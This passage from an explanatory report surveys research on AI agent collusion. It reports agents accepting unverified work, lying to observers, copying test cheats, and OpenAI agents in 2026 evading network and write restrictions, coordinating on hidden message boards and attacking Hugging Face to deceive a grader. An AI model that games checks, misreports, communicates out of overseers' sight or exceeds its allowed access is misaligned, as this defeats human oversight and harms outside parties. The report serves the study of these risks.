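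Small open models that did form alliances used them effectively. Once players had a channel, they challenged others' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Nearly three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge the partner. Unlike many agents in Colosseum, these agents carried out their plans, perhaps because not challenging one player is much easier than dividing up tasks.

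In a follow-up, agents that had accepted a neutral offer had to say publicly whether they had done so. When the observer could see only this statement, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied taking tools that were open to everyone, so it was not specifically hiding collusion. A lie in a bluffing game is weaker evidence than a lie to an employer, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on agents' own reports.

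### A rule that nobody can follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied agents whose simpler duty was to verify each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game and explains why agents stop checking. Two agents play ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and then accept or reject the other's answer. They may accept only after receiving their partner's complete work log. But a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time.

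The reward discourages agents from following the rule to reject an answer when the raw log is missing. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth, and the partner's answer is right about 87% of the time, so accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Agents follow the rule at first, but after most rejections they learn that the partner was right. One agent wrote in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and began to accept.

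Across ten models, both agents accepted without the logs at least once in 93.6% of runs. In the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues examined, the share of such episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A fine for approving bad work would have to be surprisingly large. Suppose a verdict scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with an additional penalty λ (lambda) for accepting a wrong answer. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting blindly pays whenever

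λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

Agents have a stronger incentive to skip the check when they are better at their tasks. To make checking worthwhile, the penalty must exceed 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99.

Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. Cahyono, who reran the game with three models, found an explicit agreement in only 9 of 45 pairs. In one, a Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the other 36 pairs, agents relaxed the rule without agreeing to. Cahyono considers it reasonable to accept a summary when nobody can send the full log. Luo and colleagues compare the game to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together against an evaluation, but the agents here mostly drifted into breaking a rule they could not satisfy. Still, anyone who relied on their verdicts would have lost the check those verdicts were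 meant to provide. In Luo and colleagues' own runs, about one verdict in ten approved a wrong answer.

### Ending the reward, replacing a partner and wiping memory

Cahyono mainly asked what keeps this behaviour going. The experiment saved each pair's history after both agents had accepted each other's unverified work twice. It then continued the same history under different conditions, so the comparisons don't depend on which pairs happened to collude. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work without the logs in the next few episodes, with 15 pairs for each model.

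| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 points, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
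| Both memories wiped, reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ending the reward made little difference except to GPT-6 Luna pairs, which still accepted each other's work in more than half of the episodes. Pairs that had never received a reward did not do this at all, so the reward starts the behaviour but is not needed to sustain it.

Replacing one agent after the reward had ended stopped joint acceptance, because the newcomer rejected everything. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. In 15 of 30 Luna runs, the remaining agent and the newcomer accepted each other's work twice within five episodes, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run, whether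 one or both agents were new. The Q-learning sellers, by contrast, lost most of their coordination when they met new partners.

An agent that keeps accepting while its partner rejects has no favour to return, and has probably just learned that a summary is good enough. In a small extra test, an auditor asked Luna agents whether the full log had arrived. If an agent honestly said "no", its partner lost 10 points, so colluding agents would have had good reason to lie. None of the 60 replies lied to protect the partner, although the same agents had accepted 50 of 60 answers without the log.

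Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every pair, but deleting part of the record was much less reliable. After the reward had ended, removing past chat stopped the behaviour in Luna pairs, cut Gemini's rate to 45% and left DeepSeek's at 100%. Removing private reflections had little effect on any of them. This is somewhat surprising, because reflections seem important at the start. Luo and colleagues report that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without a log. Once an agent has a record of past acceptances, that record may be enough to sustain the behaviour without the reflection.

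A more practical remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told established pairs that they could now send complete logs, then gave one agent faulty work to check. Across all three models, the agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They used the evidence as soon as they had it, which is another sign that they were not loyal to each other.

These results come from pairs that began colluding fairly quickly and could read their entire history, so collusion may be less persistent in other settings. When the task was searching databases instead of checking code, telling five Luna pairs that the reward had ended almost stopped the collusion.

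Training can also help if it penalizes agents for accepting work they haven't checked. Luo and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct verdict based on the full log and −1 for an incorrect one. Without the log, it got 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the partner's answer was right. After 192 practice runs, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the logs fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss in how well they did their own tasks. When a trained agent had an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. When logs could be sent, unverified approvals of correct work fell only from 47.5% to 33% of verdicts, though in many of these cases most or all of the log had arrived in some form.

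### Copying a cheat without agreeing to it

Agents can also spread misconduct by imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

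When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agreement and imitation are easy to confuse because both can leave a group of agents breaking the same rule. In an agreement, each agent acts partly because it expects the others to do their share, while an imitator needs only an example. Vaid's results fit imitation much better. When the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it kept quiet. Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. No agent's result depended on whether its teammates cheated, so they had nothing to trade. This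 copying falls outside the definition of collusion as cooperation, but it leaves the person who asked for working code no better off than collusion would.

The example seems to show agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Even without an example, one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A cheat that has been caught can therefore still spread if it stays in a file that other agents read.

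Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two problems used in the networks, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The planted cheater cannot explain all of this, because its six neighbours make up only about 3% of the agents that were free to choose. Some of the others probably cheated because they had seen honest code fail, since seeing such failures raised cheating in a separate experiment. On the other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

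Agents' behavior also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while GPT-5.6 Terra cheated in 58% of cases in a similar experiment. But Vaid cites work by Hu and co-authors in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be premature to rank the developers.

As with the paired checkers, cheating carried over to new problems through the agents' memory. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

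Warnings from honest agents worked better when the system had not yet approved a cheat. After a teammate named the faulty test and repeated the rule in the chat, 20% of agents cheated when the copied work had no label, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted.

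## Moltbook: what agents did on an open social platform

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic groups called submolts. When it opened in late January 2026, only AI agents were supposed to post, while humans watched. The agents in the earlier cases had a job, such as selling cola or checking code, but Moltbook let agents talk without giving them a particular task. With tens of thousands of agents, it seems a good place to check whether they form alliances without being asked to.

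Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how they took part. At intervals of four hours or more, a "heartbeat" woke the agent, which looked through recent posts, decided whether to write anything and went dormant until the next one. It could also reply immediately if another agent mentioned it. Two text files shaped what it wrote. SOUL.md described its personality, and SKILL.md, which came from Moltbook, suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today".

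Owners could steer an agent by editing its personality file or by telling it to post about something right away. Anyone with an agent's access key, including its owner, could also post in its name. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing about 1.5 million of these keys. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in early February, and owners then had to log their agents in again.

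Meta agreed to buy the platform in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI division. A Meta spokesperson praised their idea of "connecting agents through an always-on directory" (Ars Technica, *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network*, 2026). The main studies of Moltbook cover the weeks before the sale.

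### A church with 51 subscribers

Within days of the launch, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and planning a language that humans could not read. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, examined 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the first nine days. They report that agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Their evidence is mainly a keyword search, which found about 100,000 mentions each of governance and the economy. A keyword search can't show whether agents follow a rule or somebody merely announced it. It can also overcount badly. More than half of all posts matched a cryptocurrency keyword, but most of those contained "MOLT", which is also part of the platform's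 name.

The submolt for Crustafarianism, a religion with five tenets and a lobster god, had only 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in 900 of all posts on the platform. Of all posts, 0.47% were hostile to humans and 9.9% were friendly to them.

There is better evidence for shared habits. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents for a month. It sorted the posts in 189 large submolts into groups of similar posts, then used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 submolts, at least one group did. Agents also objected when automated token posts flooded the platform. Of 886 distinct posts that discussed the flood in submolts devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Some of the complaints came from submolts that the flood had not reached.

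What Feng and colleagues call norm enforcement was weak. They counted about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and a complaint carries no penalty for the spammer.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 185,000 active agents reproduced many statistical regularities of human online communities. Because these regularities describe the population as a whole, they don't show whether any two agents support each other.

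### Telling agents from their owners

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that humans were prompting. The method relies on the heartbeat. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a human gives instructions at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is 0.16. Another agent posts after gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.2 and 7.5 hours. The average is again 4 hours, but the CoV is 1.23. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced.

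Only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also identified the first account to post about each of six themes that had made headlines.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of content after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
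| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence that humans started them, because autonomous accounts were rare. If the four first accounts that could be classified had been drawn at random, all four would have fallen outside the autonomous group about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li reads the declines after the shutdown as a sign that the themes needed human effort, but they could have faded anyway, and talk of "my human" fell sharply even though Moltbook's own file had suggested it.

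The percentages also have problems, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability p, its CoV is about √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three heartbeats in four. An agent that posted at one heartbeat in four would have a CoV of 0.87 and count as unclear, even if its owner never intervened.

The shutdown could also make regular agents look irregular. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of 1.44, well inside the human-influenced range. When describing the calculation, Li doesn't mention excluding the shutdown. In two four-day periods after the restart, the autonomous share was 48% and 39%, compared with 15.3% overall. Shorter periods leave less room for irregularity, so this only partly supports the objection, but the overall figure probably understates how many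 agents were running on their own schedule.

A regular posting schedule doesn't prove that an agent acted independently, since a person can put an advertisement on a timer. In one cluster of 156 posts about minting a token called CLAW, Li's method classed 64% as autonomous.

Li's checks supported the method less as the data grew. In Li's first version, dated five days earlier, 26.5% of classifiable accounts were autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced, and accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have throwaway owners and promotional content. In the later version, neither owners nor content had any clear relation to timing. That left the shutdown as the main test, but Li describes it inconsistently, saying in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents resumed before their owners re-engaged.

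Other evidence supports the broad conclusion that humans were heavily involved. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Humans exploiting the security holes staged the viral post about a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The staged post is stronger evidence than the timing of activity, but it is only one post.

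### Agents that rarely answered back

An alliance needs agents that keep dealing with each other, which was rare on Moltbook. When one agent had commented on another, the second had commented back in 4.1% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' data, 2.9% in Feng and colleagues' and 1.1% in Li's. Li gives 20% to 30% as typical of human social networks. That may be too high a standard for a forum of strangers, but Williams and Ferdinand, cited in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), also found much lower reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit and Bluesky.

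Conversations were also short. Nearly 89% of comments in the nine-day data replied directly to a post, and no thread went more than four replies deep. The heartbeat probably explains part of this. An agent that returns after four hours finds a feed full of new posts by strangers, and 86% of first contacts in Li's data began with a new post that had few votes. Agents may have ignored one another mostly because the site kept showing them posts by agents they hadn't met.

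Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents learned from the votes on their posts. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and measured whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. They then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random and got almost identical results, so votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote. Agents also didn't write posts more like the ones they had commented on. The most influential agents changed from day to day.

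Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about votes. They found that popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, and that 71% of agents then moved further from their stated personality. But agents that keep posting have more chances to become popular, and agents drifted from their personalities over time anyway. Without a shuffled comparison, these patterns are weak evidence of learning. The shuffled test is more convincing, though agents that never checked their votes could not have learned from them.

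### One owner, many accounts

Some accounts clearly acted together. Four of them wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, almost all on 5 February itself. After that day their share fell to 0.5%. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four. However, their comments were more varied than average, so several operators or a set of different prompts could also be responsible.

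Three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. Each of these posts had more than 580,000 votes, although they counted only 27,269 agents. One of those agents had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. A high score on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that other agents supported a post.

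Zhang and colleagues found signs that 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, were under shared control, including numbered names, identical text and matching hours of activity. The largest family had 141 accounts named "coalition_node" followed by a number. Despite the name, these accounts probably belonged to one owner, like the fake sellers in the simulated used-car market, rather than to a coalition.

The closest thing to an open offer of collusion was a post titled "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", which Li classes as spam. It seems to be an offer to trade votes, since karma is an agent's accumulated score. Accounts with very irregular timing posted it 118 times in identical form.

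*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) searched for coordination more systematically. It looked for bursts in which at least five agents commented or voted on the same post within ten minutes, and found 5,479. On average, a burst involved nine agents and lasted four minutes. Posts with a burst drew about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one.

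The bursts could have happened without a plan. At its peak, Moltbook had about 10,000 active agents a day. If each woke every four hours, about 170 would wake in any four minutes, and nine of them could easily react to the same prominent post. The engagement figure is also partly circular, because the burst itself adds comments and votes. Mukherjee and colleagues note that coordination can be harmless and that their labels, which rely on the platform's spam flags, are not ground truth.

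### Tokens without a visible market

Most of Moltbook's economy was token minting. Under a convention called mbc-20, an agent could claim new tokens by posting a short line of code. Feng and colleagues found that these posts made up 57.2% of all posts in the first month. On 9 February there were 356,389, or 96% of that day's posts. Li's collection, supposedly complete up to 10 February, contains only 226,938 posts in total, so estimates of how much of Moltbook was spam depend heavily on the data set.

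An agent can mint tokens without a partner, so even half a million minting posts are not evidence of trade. Much of the activity was also centrally run. In the nine-day data, the same minting message for the CLAW token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Other agents showed little enthusiasm for these posts, which had an average score of 1.3.

Some agents advertised services. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the best-connected agents with their self-descriptions. One offered to help agents launch their own tokens, another to let them tip one another in MOLT, and a third to help them connect securely. The descriptions don't show whether any agent accepted these offers. Feng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues counted posts rather than payments, so their results don't show this either. Tracing the tokens from wallet to wallet, as Ling and colleagues did for payments between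 agents on x402, would be a better test.

Human speculation is easier to document. Li mentions a memecoin, a token with little purpose beyond speculation, that rose 1,800% on the idea that machines had become sentient. On Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues found only 35 posts that explicitly discussed the $MOLT token. After the shutdown, the share of promotional posts rose from 20% to 28%. Li attributes this to the owners who had something to sell logging their agents back in the quickest.

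### Testing whether agents could cooperate

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tested cooperation more directly. They searched 60,045 technical threads from the first three weeks for signs of joint problem-solving, which they defined as at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of discussion. Only 164 threads, about one in 366, qualified. They scored each of these from 0 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as a success. About 11 threads (6.7%) succeeded, and the average score was well below that of comparable threads with a single agent.

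The comparison is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. Yee and Koh acknowledge that threads that attract several agents may involve harder problems. The scoring also favours code, whose presence, syntax and tests account for 0.7 of the possible points. If three agents solved a problem without writing code, their thread would score at most 0.3 and count as a failure.

*Governance by Design* (2026) interprets the 6.7% as evidence that agents coordinate, but too unreliably to support institutions. That reading seems generous, because single agents did better. The small number of joint threads is more informative than their scores because it doesn't depend on how anyone grades the results.

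Zhang and colleagues found 3,083 pairs of agents in which each had replied to the other, about 2% of all pairs that had any contact. These pairs are the most relevant to alliances, but the researchers did not follow them to see whether the two agents kept helping each other, or whether the same owner ran both. So far, Moltbook provides good evidence that agents quickly adopt the language of a group, including tenets, manifestos and calls for unity, but very little evidence that they stand by one another.

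Agents on Moltbook may still have been capable of forming alliances. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out that Moltbook gave agents no outside task that their interaction had to serve. An agent that gains nothing from an ally has no reason to keep one. But a shared task is not always enough. The same paper cites Silo-Bench, a test in which each agent holds part of the information needed for an answer. Agents exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to combine what they knew, and groups of fifty or more never solved the hardest tasks. Later in 2026, agents that shared a difficult task and a common obstacle coordinated on a public site.

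## The message boards that OpenAI's agents used in 2026

Unlike the agents on Moltbook, many of OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 had difficult or timed tasks but no permitted way to contact one another. They set up message boards anyway, mostly to trade answers and methods for getting through their tests.

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on public websites, most on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki that had been edited only 20 times in a decade. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors published the posts with an analysis, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). The agents signed their posts with 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

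### From saved links to shared answers

The agents had to answer questions by looking things up on the web, usually five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, followed by a break of about 43 minutes. It didn't know what the next question would be, but it could use the break to search and run experiments. OpenAI allowed the agents to read the web and tried to stop them from writing to it, but the agents found a way around the restriction.

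Suppose 50 copies of a model get the same question and each needs ten minutes to answer it. If one copy finishes early and spends a minute posting its answer to the message board, it can save the other 49 about eight hours in total. But posting doesn't raise its own score, so an agent that cared only about its own result would read the board but never post.

The first posts on DSEwiki, on 24 May, were lists of useful links, which an agent might save for itself as much as for others. On 16 June, activity jumped, and agents began to address one another directly, ask for answers and pool their results. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), they made about 13,000 edits in the following week.

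A human moderator had already cleaned up some of the pages on 2 June. On 19 June an agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. In one notice, an agent told readers where to look "if this page vanishes". This makes sense only if it expected others to come looking, so the notice is better evidence of coordination than any list of links.

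As well as answers, the agents shared a way around OpenAI's network restrictions. One agent posted it on 20 June, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Others tried to predict which questions they would get, or posed as the site's moderators. The posts stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

Von Arx and colleagues could read what the agents posted but not their private reasoning, which only OpenAI has. They therefore call their account a best guess, and they don't know whether the agents were in training or being tested. It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, but no one outside OpenAI can check this. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers have since found agent activity on 12 more sites, some of it from before or after the period the original analysis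 covered.

### A message board inside OpenAI

The evidence is much better for a second group of agents, which in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

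OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all downloaded software through the same internal package system. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages in that system, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

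By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that won the July games in Vending-Bench Arena.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed that a grader would read their records and reject any code they had obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

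The agents quickly developed rules for working together. They claimed tasks, asked others to hold off and gave one another a chance to veto risky steps. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose.

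These rules worked unevenly. One agent that had built a replacement file waited, announced a countdown and went ahead only after no one vetoed the change. The file's owner later thanked it. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a riskier step. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What agents gave up for one another

Unlike sellers who join a cartel to earn more, agents on this board often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could make them fail. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers whose budgets were nearly used up. When one volunteer tried to delay, a recruiter urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

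The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because many volunteers believed that the grader had already disqualified them, so they expected to lose little by ending their runs early. The agents' concern for the group affected what they did, but it had limits. One agent with a good deal to lose had proposed a type of experiment that many others then tried, but when its own turn came, it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit and withdrew.

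Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
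|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents therefore seem to have joined because they thought the attack might help them pass, while about a fifth also wanted to help the others. Following peers' example resembles the copying that Vaid measured among programming agents. But as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the example of others may only have given them an excuse.

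A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea after a peer vetoed it as social engineering. But no agent alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered doing so, and some agents treated the board as the authority to report to.

One weakness of these findings is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, because there was far too much for them to read, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found many errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

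The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had behaved similarly to OpenAI's models. They had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson describes the case and considers it less serious than the OpenAI incident.

### Why the agents found one another

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face case were stuck on the same kind of problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with a larger budget for reasoning were also more likely to take part. This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board.

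Agents can also look for help when their task is possible. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that the wiki agents had ordinary lookup questions. A time limit may have given them enough reason to look for help, but this is a guess without access to their reasoning.

Because many copies of one model were running, it was more likely that an agent would be looking when a message appeared and that its readers would understand it at once. The copies also tended to have the same ideas. On 8 July, two groups of agents began leaving messages in the package system within hours of each other, apparently independently. Two agents later invented personal mailboxes, also apparently independently.

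In both cases the agents also had a shared place where they could write. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes left notes in shared systems, often as memory or to test something. Other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that other agents were present and that they could use the system to collaborate. The wiki's progress from lists of links to direct messages fits this pattern well.

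OpenAI's agents began exchanging notes in the package system in May, when one wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" After agents overloaded the system in early July, OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found new ways to leave messages.

Training may explain why the agents were so quick. OpenAI teaches its models to hand parts of a job to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. The company believes this habit of collaborating carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. When it reviewed past training, it also found rare cases in which training had reinforced agents for improvising their own channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

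The review supports the claim that training strengthened the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that training with subagents started it, because agents could also have learned from ordinary rewards that help from others raises their scores. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained with the official tool would help show which explanation is right. Anderson would find subagent training the less worrying explanation, because the alternative is that agents learned to recruit one another as a general strategy.

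Deference to other agents may also be part of the explanation, though this is less certain. An OpenAI researcher told the outside investigators that training to collaborate might have led agents to treat requests on the board as instructions. Some agents did talk this way, and one volunteer reasoned that it "should obey" the collective. But only a quarter of the agents in the table gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining the attack, so obedience was probably not the main reason agents joined.

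It is also uncertain whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face picked up habits from the wiki agents. Von Arx and colleagues believe that the two groups were distinct, partly because the wiki agents had permission to read the web. But messages on the July board began with "zz", which Mowshowitz traces to the wiki, where ZZZ protected pages from deletion in alphabetical order. If he is right, training may have carried the convention over. The shared prefix is weak evidence, though, because an agent that wanted its messages to stand out in a long list could easily think of it independently.

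Some commentators saw the boards as secret AI civilisations. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* attributes this reaction to familiar stories about superintelligent AI breaking free. The agents developed customs and a division of labour, but they kept working towards the modest goal of passing a test.

### What OpenAI knew and disclosed

OpenAI had early signs of both incidents. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to discover that agents were using the package system as a message board, but the staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time. On 20 July it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which it disclosed the next day. Nobody had been reading the agents' logs during the attack.

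The dispute is mostly about the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues found that it received visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI on 21 June, the day before the posts stopped, and from 33 such addresses on 26 June. They infer that OpenAI discovered the wiki and probably intervened, but the company did not mention it in its August report. Wijk and colleagues did not mention it either, but OpenAI had limited their investigation to events from 26 June onwards, four days after most of the wiki activity ended.

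Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, a denial Willison considers quite narrow. The company also defended treating the two cases differently. According to SiliconANGLE, it handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach because the agents had compromised another company's systems, and regarded the wiki posts as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research.

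That distinction makes some sense for a security team but is less helpful for studying collusion. Agents with harmless tasks had also coordinated, on the wiki, weeks before the attack. Mowshowitz argues that companies should not be free to decide whether to disclose such events. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), a voluntary scheme, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

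OpenAI's customers use its models under different conditions, with the instructions and software built into its products. In preliminary tests, these reduced agents' tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that an attack like the one in July is much less likely in ordinary use. But the tests measured break-ins, so the result may not apply to coordination like that of the wiki agents, who mainly shared answers over several weeks.

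## Attempts to prevent collusion, and what competition law covers

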